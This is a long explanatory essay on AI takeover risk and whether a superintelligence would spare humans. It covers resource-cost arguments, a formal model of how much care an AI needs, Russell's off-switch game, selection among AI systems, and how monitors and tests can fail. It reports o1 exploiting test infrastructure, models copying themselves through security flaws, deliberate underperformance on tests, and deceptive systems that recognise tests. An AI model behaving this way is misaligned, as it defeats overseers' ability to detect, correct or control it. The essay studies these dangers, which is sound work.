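In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly observes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily. They could if humans had no leverage, so the argument from convergence is strongest in the situation this section considers. It still depends on the AI having an open-ended goal.

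### The price of sunlight

Optimists often say that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies by working out what leaving it alone would cost. The Earth's radius r is about 6,400 km, and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 million km. It blocks a disc of area πr², while the Sun's light at that distance spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth therefore intercepts this fraction of the Sun's output:

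r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Suppose an AI builds a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light. Leaving a hole so that sunlight could still reach the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who is worth $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but would not necessarily give.

Yudkowsky's point is that a low price alone gives Arnault no reason to pay for something he doesn't want, not that Arnault never gives money away. A fortune of $170 billion would cover about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, but there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on. Even if he spent his fortune at random, he would probably never pay for any particular one of them.

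Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about humans, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all living people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Accommodating people takes much more than keeping their bodies running, but the calculation shows how little energy an AI would need to set aside if it wanted them to survive.

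The argument is valid for an AI that has no concern for humans and can always use a little more energy, since such an AI would lose energy by leaving the hole and gain nothing. But the comparison with Arnault is misleading in one respect, because humans would be asking to keep sunlight they already have. Many people who would refuse to give a beggar $77 would not rob him of it. That difference would not matter to a wholly indifferent AI, but it might matter to one with even a slight reluctance to do harm.

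### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI with satiable goals would stop gathering resources once it had enough. If it only wanted to run a research station on the Moon, it would have no use for a Dyson shell. Mohseni accepts that AI systems might have such goals, and that humans could then keep what they had before.

Yudkowsky thinks companies will not settle for easygoing AI. If OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks training AI to solve harder problems makes it more persistent. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. During a security test, the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a flaw in the test's infrastructure, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer.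 Yudkowsky compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without feeling anything, because it searches so well for ways to win.

The episode is good evidence that this kind of training produces persistence, but poor evidence that it produces open-ended goals, because the model's task had a definite end. An AI could pursue every task relentlessly and have no goals between tasks. But some tasks, such as increasing a company's profits, have no natural end, and companies have an obvious reason to assign them.

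Yudkowsky also argues that an agent that accepts any result above a certain standard might meet that standard by building a successor that always wants more. He adds that if training gives an AI a hundred different desires, one open-ended desire among them is enough to make it want all the Sun's energy. The second argument seems stronger, because an agent that accepts any adequate result could just as well meet its standard without building a dangerous successor.

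An AI whose goal has a definite end can still find uses for extra resources. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make a million paperclips and keeps going because it can never be certain it has succeeded. But the benefit of continuing soon becomes tiny. If the AI is already 99.9999% sure it has succeeded, using everything on Earth could raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. An AI with no concern for humans might still think this worth doing, but a little concern might be enough to stop it. A satiable goal therefore protects people much better if the AI also has some concern for them.

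Satiable goals do not remove every motive for harm. An AI that wants only a research station still has to defend it and might see humans as a threat. People may also want more than food and comfort. Mohseni points out that if they value being able to correct the AI, even an AI with satiable goals must care about them to some extent before it will accept correction.

### Less able to resist, but less worth attacking

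In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that as humans lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less important. He compares humans in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in anyone's way, so hardly anyone has a reason to act against them. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have good reason to oppose them.

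This is a good reply to the claim that an AI would kill humans because they threaten it. Once humans can no longer build or support a rival AI, that motive disappears. But the overall danger could still increase, because an AI without concern for humans will attack whenever it would gain more than it would lose, and both amounts shrink as humans weaken. Suppose that by removing humans, the AI would at first gain 10 units and lose 50, so it leaves them alone. Once humans are weaker, it would gain 1 unit and lose 0.1, so it attacks even though the gain is smaller.

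Entities that do not need humans would still gain something by displacing them as long as humans occupy something useful. Hunter-gatherers have lost most of their land to farmers, ranchers and states, who often wanted the land whether or not its inhabitants were dangerous.

Barnett considers a similar objection, that humans might be more like wild animals, which people kill by clearing forests even though the animals threaten nobody. He gives three reasons to expect better treatment for humans:

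- they can talk, plan, organise and make agreements, which makes it easier to fit them into a society run by AI;
- they could enhance their abilities or upload their minds, and so keep up;
- AI systems might adopt a norm against harming weaker agents, because each may one day be weaker than its successors, much as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old.

The ability to make agreements makes it easier for the AI to accommodate humans, but gives it no reason to do so. Enhancement would help only the humans who chose it and could get it, and would leave the rest as weak as before. A norm that protects the weak could restrain even an uncaring AI, if the AI expected its successors to keep the norm and the norm covered humans as well as older AI systems.

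In the comments on Barnett's post, the researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that such a norm would last. He thinks about 99% of people want to act in ways that people they respect would approve of, and that they shame and punish those who break the rules, even when they lose something by doing so. If 99% of a society lacked this motive, he argues, nobody could count on its police, judges or soldiers to enforce anything against their own interests.

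Barnett replies that respect for property and contracts is mostly something societies learned because it worked, and that rational AI systems facing similar problems would learn it too. This may well be true of their dealings with one another, but they could make an exception for humans, as they could with the shared law that Hanson relies on.

### A trace of concern

Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from how little an AI would lose by sparing humans. If it would lose almost nothing, even a tiny preference in their favour would be enough for it to spare them. In his reply to Soares, he guesses that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which he thinks would barely reduce what it could eventually collect.

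A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on things it hardly cares about, such as preserving the environment or treating fictional characters well. Christiano expects the preferences of AI systems to be messy, as human preferences are. He sees many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it, and no convincing reason to be sure that it wouldn't.

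Sparing humans would also take a smaller share of the AI's resources as it expanded. If it collected the light of a thousand stars like the Sun, letting sunlight reach the Earth would mean giving up less than a trillionth of that light. An AI that wanted these particular people to survive could therefore spare them more easily every year, although a concern that required more resources as the AI grew would not become easier to satisfy in the same way.

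Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But such an AI might replace humans with versions it preferred, just as people who want to preserve nature might also change it to suit their tastes, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. Soares concludes that making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

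His reason, given in the essay *Niceness is unnatural*, is that human kindness depends on many details of the human mind, and a mind that differed greatly in those details would probably end up with something humans would not recognise as kindness. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, another page on the website of their book, he and Yudkowsky include a parable about a being that wants as many titanium cubes as possible. Humans who filled galaxies with happy people would never set one aside for titanium cubes, however many they had. They would seem as single-minded to that being as an AI that never left room for people would seem to us.

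The parable illustrates having no interest in something, whereas Christiano is discussing a slight interest. The two sides also differ on what that interest would have to include. A reluctance to kill existing people is much simpler than a full understanding of human welfare, and it might be enough for survival. Accommodation requires more, since an AI could keep people alive in conditions that none of them would choose. Christiano also recognises that if sparing humans would take almost no resources, a slight dislike of them could be as decisive as a slight liking.

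Leaving humans alone could also mean giving up much more than his figures suggest. Christiano thinks that if humans die after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between powerful AI systems. AI systems as a group would gain almost nothing from expanding a few days sooner. But a single system that got a few days ahead of its rivals might win a much larger share of everything, so it would have a strong reason to use whatever resources people had. Rivalry between AI systems, which helps humans get better terms while the systems still need them, could therefore endanger humans once the systems no longer need them. Soares expects less of this danger because he thinks one AI would probably win quickly.

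Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. Another commenter first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about 20%. These are personal judgements, but they show that people can take the danger seriously and still doubt that a takeover would mean extinction.

Whether AI systems have even a trace of concern for humans depends mainly on how people train them. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects AI systems to share many human social and moral concepts because they learn from human data. That makes human-like concern more likely than it would be in a mind chosen at random. But a system can understand a moral concept without acting on it, as swindlers do when they use their understanding of trust to cheat people.

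### Humans as a source of knowledge

An AI might keep humans because it wanted to learn from them. A commenter on Soares's post lists humans' scientific value among the motives that his argument leaves out. Mild curiosity might be enough, since keeping humans would take so few resources. Humans are the only species known to have built a technological civilisation. An AI that expected to meet other such civilisations might want to study the one that had produced it, and might learn most by leaving humans undisturbed.

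But curiosity would protect only what the AI was curious about, which might be a few thousand people, some brain scans or a detailed set of records. Humans, for example, eradicated smallpox but kept samples of the virus in two laboratories. The AI's interest might also fade as it learned more, and research subjects usually have little freedom. Curiosity is therefore a better reason to expect some humans to survive than to expect humanity to have acceptable lives.

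### Whether reason brings moral regard

Satiable goals, a trace of concern for humans and curiosity about them would most likely have to come from training. Some other reasons for restraint depend more on philosophy. Christiano suggests, for example, that surviving civilisations might simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare humans to be safe. This would supply the motive that Good's Meta-Golden Rule seemed to lack. Whether an AI should act on that possibility depends on disputed questions about how to reason under such uncertainty, and Soares finds such arguments implausible.

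A more direct argument is that reasoning well would lead a superintelligence to respect humans. Chalmers contrasts two accounts of value. On a Humean account, rationality helps agents get what they want but does not determine what they ultimately want. On a Kantian account, a sufficiently rational agent would also recognise moral requirements.

On one common reading of Kant, a rational agent treats its own ability to choose ends as having a value that others must respect. It has no good reason to treat only its own ability this way, so consistency requires it to respect the same ability in others. On this view, Hume's imaginary creatures have a claim to justice because they are rational, even though they are too weak to resist. The same would be true of humans facing a superintelligence.

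A Humean can reply that an AI might fully understand that humans value their lives and still not care, without being wrong about any fact or choosing poor means to its ends. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is close to this view. As Tarsney explains it, an agent's intelligence has no intrinsic relationship to what it ultimately wants, so training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will value human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise hold that most possible minds would not share their own regard for beings with very different values.

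Human moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery or growing concern for animals, is weak evidence that reasoning would lead AI to wider moral regard, because the people who argued for these changes already had some sympathy for others. Their reasoning may have extended that sympathy without creating it.

Even if the Kantian account is correct, an AI could be far better than humans at science and strategy without being rational in the sense that Kant's argument requires. It might never examine its own ends, or might examine them without changing how it acted. Philosophy alone cannot settle whether training produces an agent that examines its ends and changes how it acts as a result, because that depends on how AI systems develop.

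An AI that cares about humans morally might not leave them alone either. A Kantian AI would refuse to kill people for their resources, but a utilitarian one, which aimed to create as much happiness as possible, might decide that digital minds could turn the Earth's matter and sunlight into far more happiness than humans do. It would care about humans for their own sake, but it would want to create happiness without limit, and it would see leaving humans where they are as giving up all the happiness those digital minds could have had.

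## The response from value alignment

Defenders of value alignment reject the argument's fourth premise, that the stronger party does not care about humans. People build and train AI systems, so they have a chance to decide the systems' goals, including their attitude to humans.

### What the AI should want

The simplest proposal is to make AI obedient to humans. According to Mohseni, the computer scientist Yann LeCun said in a 2024 interview that AI systems would be subservient to humans no matter how intelligent they became, because humans would set their goals. An obedient superintelligence would keep following human orders long after it stopped needing anything from humans.

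LeCun's reason holds only if AI systems end up with the goals people try to give them. Developers train today's leading systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, not by writing in goals line by line, and a system may learn a different goal that earns the same reward. Mohseni cites several experiments in which systems acted on goals their developers had not intended.

Even a perfectly obedient AI protects only the people it obeys. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experts who expect the first builder of superintelligence to keep it under control and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The rest of humanity would then depend on the builder's goodwill. In Mohseni's model, the AI would be a tool, and the relevant care would be that of the people controlling it.

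The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are. He writes that such a machine "will defer to human control actions." The reasoning comes from a model called the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published in 2017.

Suppose an AI has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the plan is worth 2 on average. If it lets people decide, and they can tell a good plan from a bad one, they will stop the bad plan and allow the good one, which is worth 6 on average. The AI prefers to leave its off switch alone because people know something about their own preferences that it doesn't.

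This reason for deferring weakens as the AI learns. Once it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9. If people also misjudge 5% of plans, asking is worth only 9.4, so the AI goes ahead. That does no harm if the AI is right about what people want. But if it has misunderstood them and doesn't suspect its mistake, people lose the ability to correct it just when they need it.

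In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton argued that an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. The comparison suits people without leverage, since a baby can neither pay its mother nor overpower her. Parents also favor their own child and do not swap it for a happier one, so an AI with this kind of care would not clear humans away to make room for digital minds that enjoyed life more.

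Parents overrule their children, but usually less and less as the children grow up. Humans would not catch up with a superintelligence unless it helped them enhance themselves, so it might go on overruling them forever, even if it looked after them very well.

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about the character and conduct they want from their models. These combine broadly good values, such as honesty and concern for others, with guidance on whose instructions the model should follow and when it should accept correction. A merely obedient system would follow an operator's order to harm everyone else, while one with good values could refuse. But the latter would act on its own judgement of what is good, so an error in its values could affect everyone. Accepting correction is meant to catch such errors, but it conflicts with the system's values whenever the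 system believes that a correction would make it worse.

### How much care is enough

Mohseni's model gives a way to work out how strongly an AI must care about humans once it no longer needs them. Care is a number α between 0 and 1. The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff:

(1 − α) × κ(1 − x) + α × u(x)

As before, x is the share of resources that humans get, κ is the AI's output per unit of resources, and u(x) is the human payoff. Suppose the AI can produce everything alone and has all the bargaining power. For each extra unit of resources it gives to humans, it loses (1 − α)κ, because it values its own output, and gains αu′, where u′ is the resulting increase in the human payoff. It keeps giving as long as the gain is larger than the loss.

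Each extra unit helps humans less than the last, so u′ falls as their share rises. For humans to end up better off than before AI, the AI must still want to give more when they reach their pre-AI baseline. At that point αu′ must be greater than (1 − α)κ, which means

α > κ / (κ + u′)

In the model, humans reach their baseline when their share is 1/s, where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. There, u′ equals s divided by e (about 2.718). If s is 5, u′ is about 1.84. The formula then gives these thresholds:

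| AI capability κ | Productivity of human resources s | Share humans need | Care required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.845 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.982 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.002 | 0.845 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | One billionth | 0.000003 |

In the first three rows, the AI becomes more capable while human needs stay the same, and the care required approaches 1. In the fourth row, human productivity has risen in step with the AI's capability, so the care required is the same as in the first row. In the last row, humans need so little that almost any care is enough.

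The table helps explain a disagreement from the previous section. Christiano thinks a tiny preference in favour of humans might save them, while Mohseni concludes that an AI with insatiable goals would have to be almost perfectly aligned. The formula is consistent with both views because only the ratio of κ to u′ matters. Christiano pictures people who need a billionth or a trillionth of what the AI has, whereas Mohseni assumes that the AI's use for resources grows faster than human needs shrink. If κ in the last row were a trillion instead of 1,000, the care required would be 0.9996, even though humans would still need only a billionth of the resources.

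Soares has a separate objection. He doubts that people can give an AI even a slight concern for humans as they actually are, and changing the ratio would not make that easier.

The individual numbers mean little because they depend on the units used to measure the AI's output. If each unit were ten times as large, the AI in the first row would have a κ of 1 instead of 10, and the care required would be 0.35 instead of 0.845, even though the AI would treat people in exactly the same way. A figure such as "90% aligned" is therefore meaningless by itself. But whatever the units, the care required approaches 1 if and only if κ keeps growing relative to u′.

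The assumption that this ratio grows without limit, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, is stronger than the claim that most goals favour gathering resources. It requires the AI to want more resources and also to value each additional unit more as it becomes more capable. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would do so, since better technology gets more paperclips out of each tonne of metal, but one that cared about the fraction of possible paperclips it had made would not.

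In his test of many combinations of parameter values, Mohseni also computed the care required under both assumptions. About 42% of the combinations required care between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, but none did otherwise. Without that growth, moderate care was enough wherever exchange alone was not.

An AI that cares about humans less than the threshold requires can still do them some good. In the first row of the table, an AI with α = 0.75 would stop giving when humans had a share of about 0.08, leaving them with roughly half their baseline payoff. With α = 0.6, it would give them nothing beyond what they could keep anyway. If the AI had less bargaining power, the requirements in the first three rows would be lower, but Mohseni proves that they could not fall below about 0.76, 0.97 and 0.997.

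The amount of care also matters less if the AI cares about the wrong thing. Training rewards something that people can measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. Mohseni lets ψ stand for how closely this measure follows real human welfare. An AI whose care for the measure is α then behaves as if its care for humans were

αψ / (1 − α + αψ)

An AI with α = 0.9 is above the first threshold of 0.845, but if ψ is 0.5, its effective care is only 0.82, which is below that threshold, and humans fall below their baseline. This calculation is fairly optimistic because it assumes the AI can't affect the part of the measure unrelated to welfare. A real system might find it easier to change what people report than to improve their lives, and might use resources to change those reports.

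Mohseni also works out how much care even an AI with a limited goal would need before it accepted correction. Let c be the weight that people place on control, ρ the chance that they would use it to correct the AI, and g the value, between 0 and 1, that the AI places on the outcome it is heading for. With full bargaining power, the AI accepts their control only if α is at least

ρg / (ρg + c)

With c = 0.2 and g = 1, the care the AI needs before it will accept oversight is 0.33 if the chance of correction is 10%, and 0.8 if it is 80%. Better oversight therefore raises the care required. Unlike the earlier threshold, this one has a limit that does not depend on capability.

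### Whether care would survive redesign

During an intelligence explosion, people might align the first AI system but have little influence over the tenth, so each generation of systems has to pass its care for humanity on to the next.

There is reason to expect an AI that cares about people to try to pass that care on to its successors, because an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. If the AI could replace itself with a faster version that didn't care about people, it would foresee that version neglecting them and count this as a serious loss. Tarsney lists keeping their present goals among the intermediate aims that most agents have.

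The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies on this tendency. It suggests that training on human writing might give AI systems about as much concern for humanity as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and required almost no resources. If the AI systems could also keep the values of all their successors from drifting, this slight concern would last indefinitely. The essay predicts that this would secure humans' survival and a good standard of living, but not a large share of the universe's resources.

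A commenter on the essay objected that commitment to one's present values, rather than to a wiser successor's better values, is a human trait that AI systems might not share. The argument for goal preservation follows from judging options by one's present goals, not from sentiment. But an AI that wants to do whatever a wiser mind would think right is an exception, because it has a reason to let its other values change. If its successors reasoned their way out of caring about humans, it might count this as progress. Alignment with broadly good values carries more of this risk than alignment with the interests of particular people.

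Goal preservation also makes mistakes in an AI's initial goals harder to fix. An AI with slightly wrong goals has the same reason to protect them as one with the right goals, so it may resist attempts to correct it. Russell's proposal is attractive mainly because a machine that is unsure of its objective has a reason to accept new information about it.

An AI may want to preserve its goals in a more capable successor but be unable to. It faces the same problem its makers faced, and the risk of failure accumulates with each generation. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of losing its care for humans, and that care never returns once lost. The chance that the care survives is about 60% after 10 generations and about 36% after 20. Keeping a 90% chance over 20 generations would require a failure rate of about 0.5% or less per generation.

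The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If they aren't, the risk could be lower or higher than calculated. A method that works for several generations might keep working, which would make the later risks smaller. It might also work only up to some level of capability and then fail every time.

AI systems would have some advantages over human researchers in aligning their successors. They could run experiments on copies of themselves, and they would think faster, so they might do years of work in a month. They would also have a motive for caution that AI companies sometimes lack, because they would lose everything they cared about if a successor turned out badly, and only some time if they waited.

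*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that for this reason the first systems able to do all research on their own might oppose building superintelligence until someone knew how to do it safely. Influential groups of them might enforce a pause lasting decades. But waiting makes sense for an AI only if nobody else is about to go ahead. The essay recognises that a reckless company, run by people or by AI systems, might build superintelligence before the others could agree to stop it. During a fast transition, a less cautious rival may build several more generations while a cautious system spends six months checking its successor.

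### Selection among AI systems

Even if every AI tried to preserve its goals, some kinds of AI would spread more than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that evolution could make the most influential AI systems selfish. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some varieties survive and multiply better than others. These conditions seem to apply to AI, because different systems compete for customers and computing power, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects this competition to weaken safety measures and favour systems that put themselves first.

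Mohseni expresses the danger as a condition. Suppose caring systems leave humans a share x_a of the resources they control, indifferent systems leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors detect an indifferent system with probability q and then take away a fraction σ of its resources. Its expected loss is σq, so the indifferent kind spreads if

σq < x_a

If x_a is 0.2 and there are no monitors, caring systems keep 80% of their resources each generation and indifferent ones keep 100%. Indifferent systems that begin with 1% of all resources would then hold more than half after 21 generations. If monitors catch half of the indifferent systems each generation and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, indifferent systems lose 15% on average, and reaching a majority takes them about 76 generations. If the monitors take 50% instead, the average loss rises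 to 25%, and the indifferent systems die out.

The outlook is worse if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems they watch, because indifferent monitors would not report other indifferent systems. In the last example, the caring systems win only while the indifferent ones hold less than 20% of the resources. Above that level, there are too few honest monitors, and the indifferent systems win. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside that population.

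The condition is much easier to meet if humans need very little. If they needed a billionth of the resources, an indifferent system would grow only a billionth faster per generation, and its share relative to the caring systems would take about 700 million generations to double. Any penalty larger than a billionth would stop that share from growing. So where slight care is enough, selection hardly works against it. But an AI that cares about people may give up more than land and sunlight. If it also slows down to check its work or refuses profitable but harmful jobs, it might easily grow 10% more slowly than a rival that does neither.

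A single caring system may not be enough to protect humans. When several AI systems care about people, each benefits when another provides for those people, so each prefers to let the others give. Mohseni shows that a system gives only when every system that cares more has already given everything it has. If systems grow according to what they keep, the generous ones shrink relative to the rest. If any system with resources cares less than the earlier threshold requires, humans eventually fall to their baseline or below. This result does not account for force, which a caring majority could use to make the others contribute, as governments do with taxpayers.

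In one simulation, Mohseni starts with a population in which 80% of systems have a care of at least 0.99, and raises their capability a thousandfold. He assumes that detection gets worse as capability rises. If the mix of systems stays fixed, the average human payoff drops below the baseline when capability has grown about 180-fold. This happens at about 110-fold with slow selection, 30-fold with medium selection, and 7-fold with fast selection.

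#### Breeding or natural selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. Domestic dogs meet the same conditions, yet breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient by deciding which dogs reproduce. Dogs that attack people often leave no offspring. AI developers likewise decide which systems to copy, sell or retire, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself with small variations and competing in the wild.

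Boudry and Friederich conclude that the results of selection depend on who controls reproduction and what they want. They do not claim that bred systems are safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, as people have bred some dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that systems which escaped human control and reproduced on their own would be very dangerous.

This reply is compatible with Mohseni's condition, because he counts a developer's decision to retire a system as a penalty. Retirement takes away everything the system has, so σ is 1. If humans need a fifth of the resources, developers can stop indifferent systems from spreading by catching just over a fifth of them in each generation. This standard is harder to meet than it may seem, because the condition applies separately to each kind of system. If every test missed one variety of indifferent system, that variety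 would spread even if developers caught most of the others.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI might hide its selfishness to improve its chances of being selected. Dog breeders rarely face this problem, since aggressive dogs don't hide their temper in order to be bred. They reply that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. They add that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

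The reply works well against the claim that evolution produces selfish AI. It does less to show that humans would be safe, because something else, such as a flaw in training, could make AI indifferent or selfish. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument does not rule out catastrophes of that kind.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the danger from evolution is closer. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. They think AI development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. Anyone can copy and modify an openly available model, and many people then decide which versions survive.

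In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that it still counts as breeding when many people do it without a central plan. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops this way, breeding plants and animals in different directions to suit their varied tastes. He accepts that some people will breed AI systems for harmful purposes, but attributes the harm to those people and not to evolution, a distinction that makes little practical difference to anyone harmed.

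Müller and his colleagues also argue that farm animals are a misleading comparison. Breeding cows for milk had no effect on people's ability to control them, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, and superior intelligence is what allows humans to control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But as he and Friederich point out in their own paper, a chess program doesn't know that it is a program or that anyone is choosing between it and its rivals. Developers have strong commercial reasons to build systems that do know these things.

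Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape and reproduce without supervision, by accident or because someone releases them. Attempts to wipe them out would favour the versions best at avoiding detection, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, in which obedient AI systems would help hunt down the escaped ones. He is optimistic because he thinks this contest could end in human extinction only if one system improved so quickly that nobody had time to respond.

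An intelligence explosion would also shift the role of breeder from humans to AI systems. Boudry and Friederich note that self-improving AI systems would probably plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection. Such systems could select for care towards humans as deliberately as any human breeder selects for a trait if they cared about humans themselves, but their foresight would not protect people if they didn't care.

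### What tests of current systems can show

Boudry finds the record so far encouraging. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed AI companies towards better alignment, and says that models have scored better on alignment tests over time. When a model behaves deceptively, its developer retrains it and selects against that behaviour in later versions.

Higher test scores could mean that the systems have become safer or that they have become better at passing. Suppose 10 out of 100 candidate systems are deceptive, and a test always catches 8 of them and never catches the other 2. After developers discard the 8, the remaining 92 systems pass however often the test is repeated, but 2 of them are still deceptive. Reducing deception from 10% to about 2% is real progress, but the perfect score makes it look as if no deceptive systems remain.

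There is a similar dispute about failures. Boudry thinks that many examples of apparent deception come from language models' tendency to continue a story. The models learned from human writing, so when a tester puts a model in a scene about a rogue AI, it produces what a rogue AI would say. If so, the behaviour is weak evidence that the model has a hidden, lasting goal. The behaviour still matters for safety, because a model that can send messages and run programs does the same damage whether it is pursuing a goal or playing a part.

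In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to studies in which current AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting security weaknesses. They think such copying would make uncontrolled evolution possible, though they do not claim that evolution caused it. The studies show that the systems can copy themselves under test conditions, but are weaker evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

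Müller and colleagues also argue that as systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that limit, it would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. Most such failures would do little damage while people could still step in and repair it, but a single failure might be irreversible once a system could override everyone.

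More tests reduce this uncertainty only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having dangerous goals, and a safe system would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 17%. If a dangerous system can usually recognise the test and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to 48%. Researchers have already got language models to deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities, according to Mohseni. A more capable system would probably be better at recognising tests, so passing would be weaker evidence of its safety.

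Failures are more informative than successes. If a training method produces a system that deceives its users, developers know that the method is unreliable and can compare it with others. They can also check whether alignment gets better or worse from one generation to the next. Steady improvement would count against the view that greater capability inevitably makes systems less safe, although the trend might not continue in systems that understood how people were testing them.

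Tests of current systems also can't reproduce the situation in the original argument. Today's systems depend on people, who supply their chips and electricity and can retrain or delete them. A system that treats people well under these conditions may care about them, or it may have learned to do what its makers reward. Either motive would produce the same behaviour until the AI no longer needed anyone's approval. Testers can tell a system that it is in charge, but a system capable of running the world would probably recognise the claim as false.

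Engineers trust a new bridge to carry loads it has never carried because they understand how steel behaves under stress. Trusting an untested superintelligence would require a comparable understanding of how training produces goals, and of how those goals change when a system gains new abilities and no longer depends on people.

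## The response from gradual scaling

Nobody can test in advance how a superintelligence would behave once it no longer needed people. A common answer is to approach that point in small steps and correct mistakes along the way. People who put their hopes in gradual change make three separate claims:

- capability, or at least its effect on society, will rise slowly enough for people to adjust;
- companies and governments should make it rise slowly, whatever would happen otherwise;
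- humans can raise their own abilities alongside the machines, so that no wide gap opens.

A person can accept one of these without accepting the others. Those who expect an explosion have the most reason to want a way to slow AI progress, while those who expect slow change anyway may see no need for one.

Slow change is supposed to let people find errors while they are small and to keep rivals close enough to check one another. It should also give lawmakers and alignment researchers time to finish their work, and everyone else time to adapt. These benefits depend on different conditions. Lawmakers need time, but rivals can check one another only if the gap between them stays small. Even if progress is slow, one company could be too far ahead for the others to check.

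### Change that comes bit by bit

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives an optimistic forecast of gradual change in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025): "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly." He thinks the takeoff has already begun and has so far been "much less weird than it seems like it should be." People were amazed when AI could write a good paragraph, and soon they were asking when it would write a good novel. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to grow rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

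The rise Altman describes is smooth, but it could still be fast. He suggests that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even a month, and that robots will soon build other robots. A quantity that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year without a sudden jump. Whether people could adapt depends on how fast things change compared with how fast they can retrain, reorganise and pass laws.

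Altman's evidence is that people have adapted well so far. But they adapted while AI still depended on them, and getting used to a technology doesn't preserve any leverage over it. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Altman tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it clearly won't be.

Besides relying on adaptation, Altman proposes that developers first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failed alignment is the social media feed, which serves users' short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. He says developers should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. His hopeful outcome therefore requires alignment to succeed,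 though gradual change might make that easier.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more detailed reason to expect slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society through the same slow process as earlier technologies, not that its effects will be minor. They compare it to the industrial revolution. Narayanan restated the argument in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), which divides the process into four stages. Models gain new capabilities, companies turn these into products, early users learn how to work with the products, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around them.

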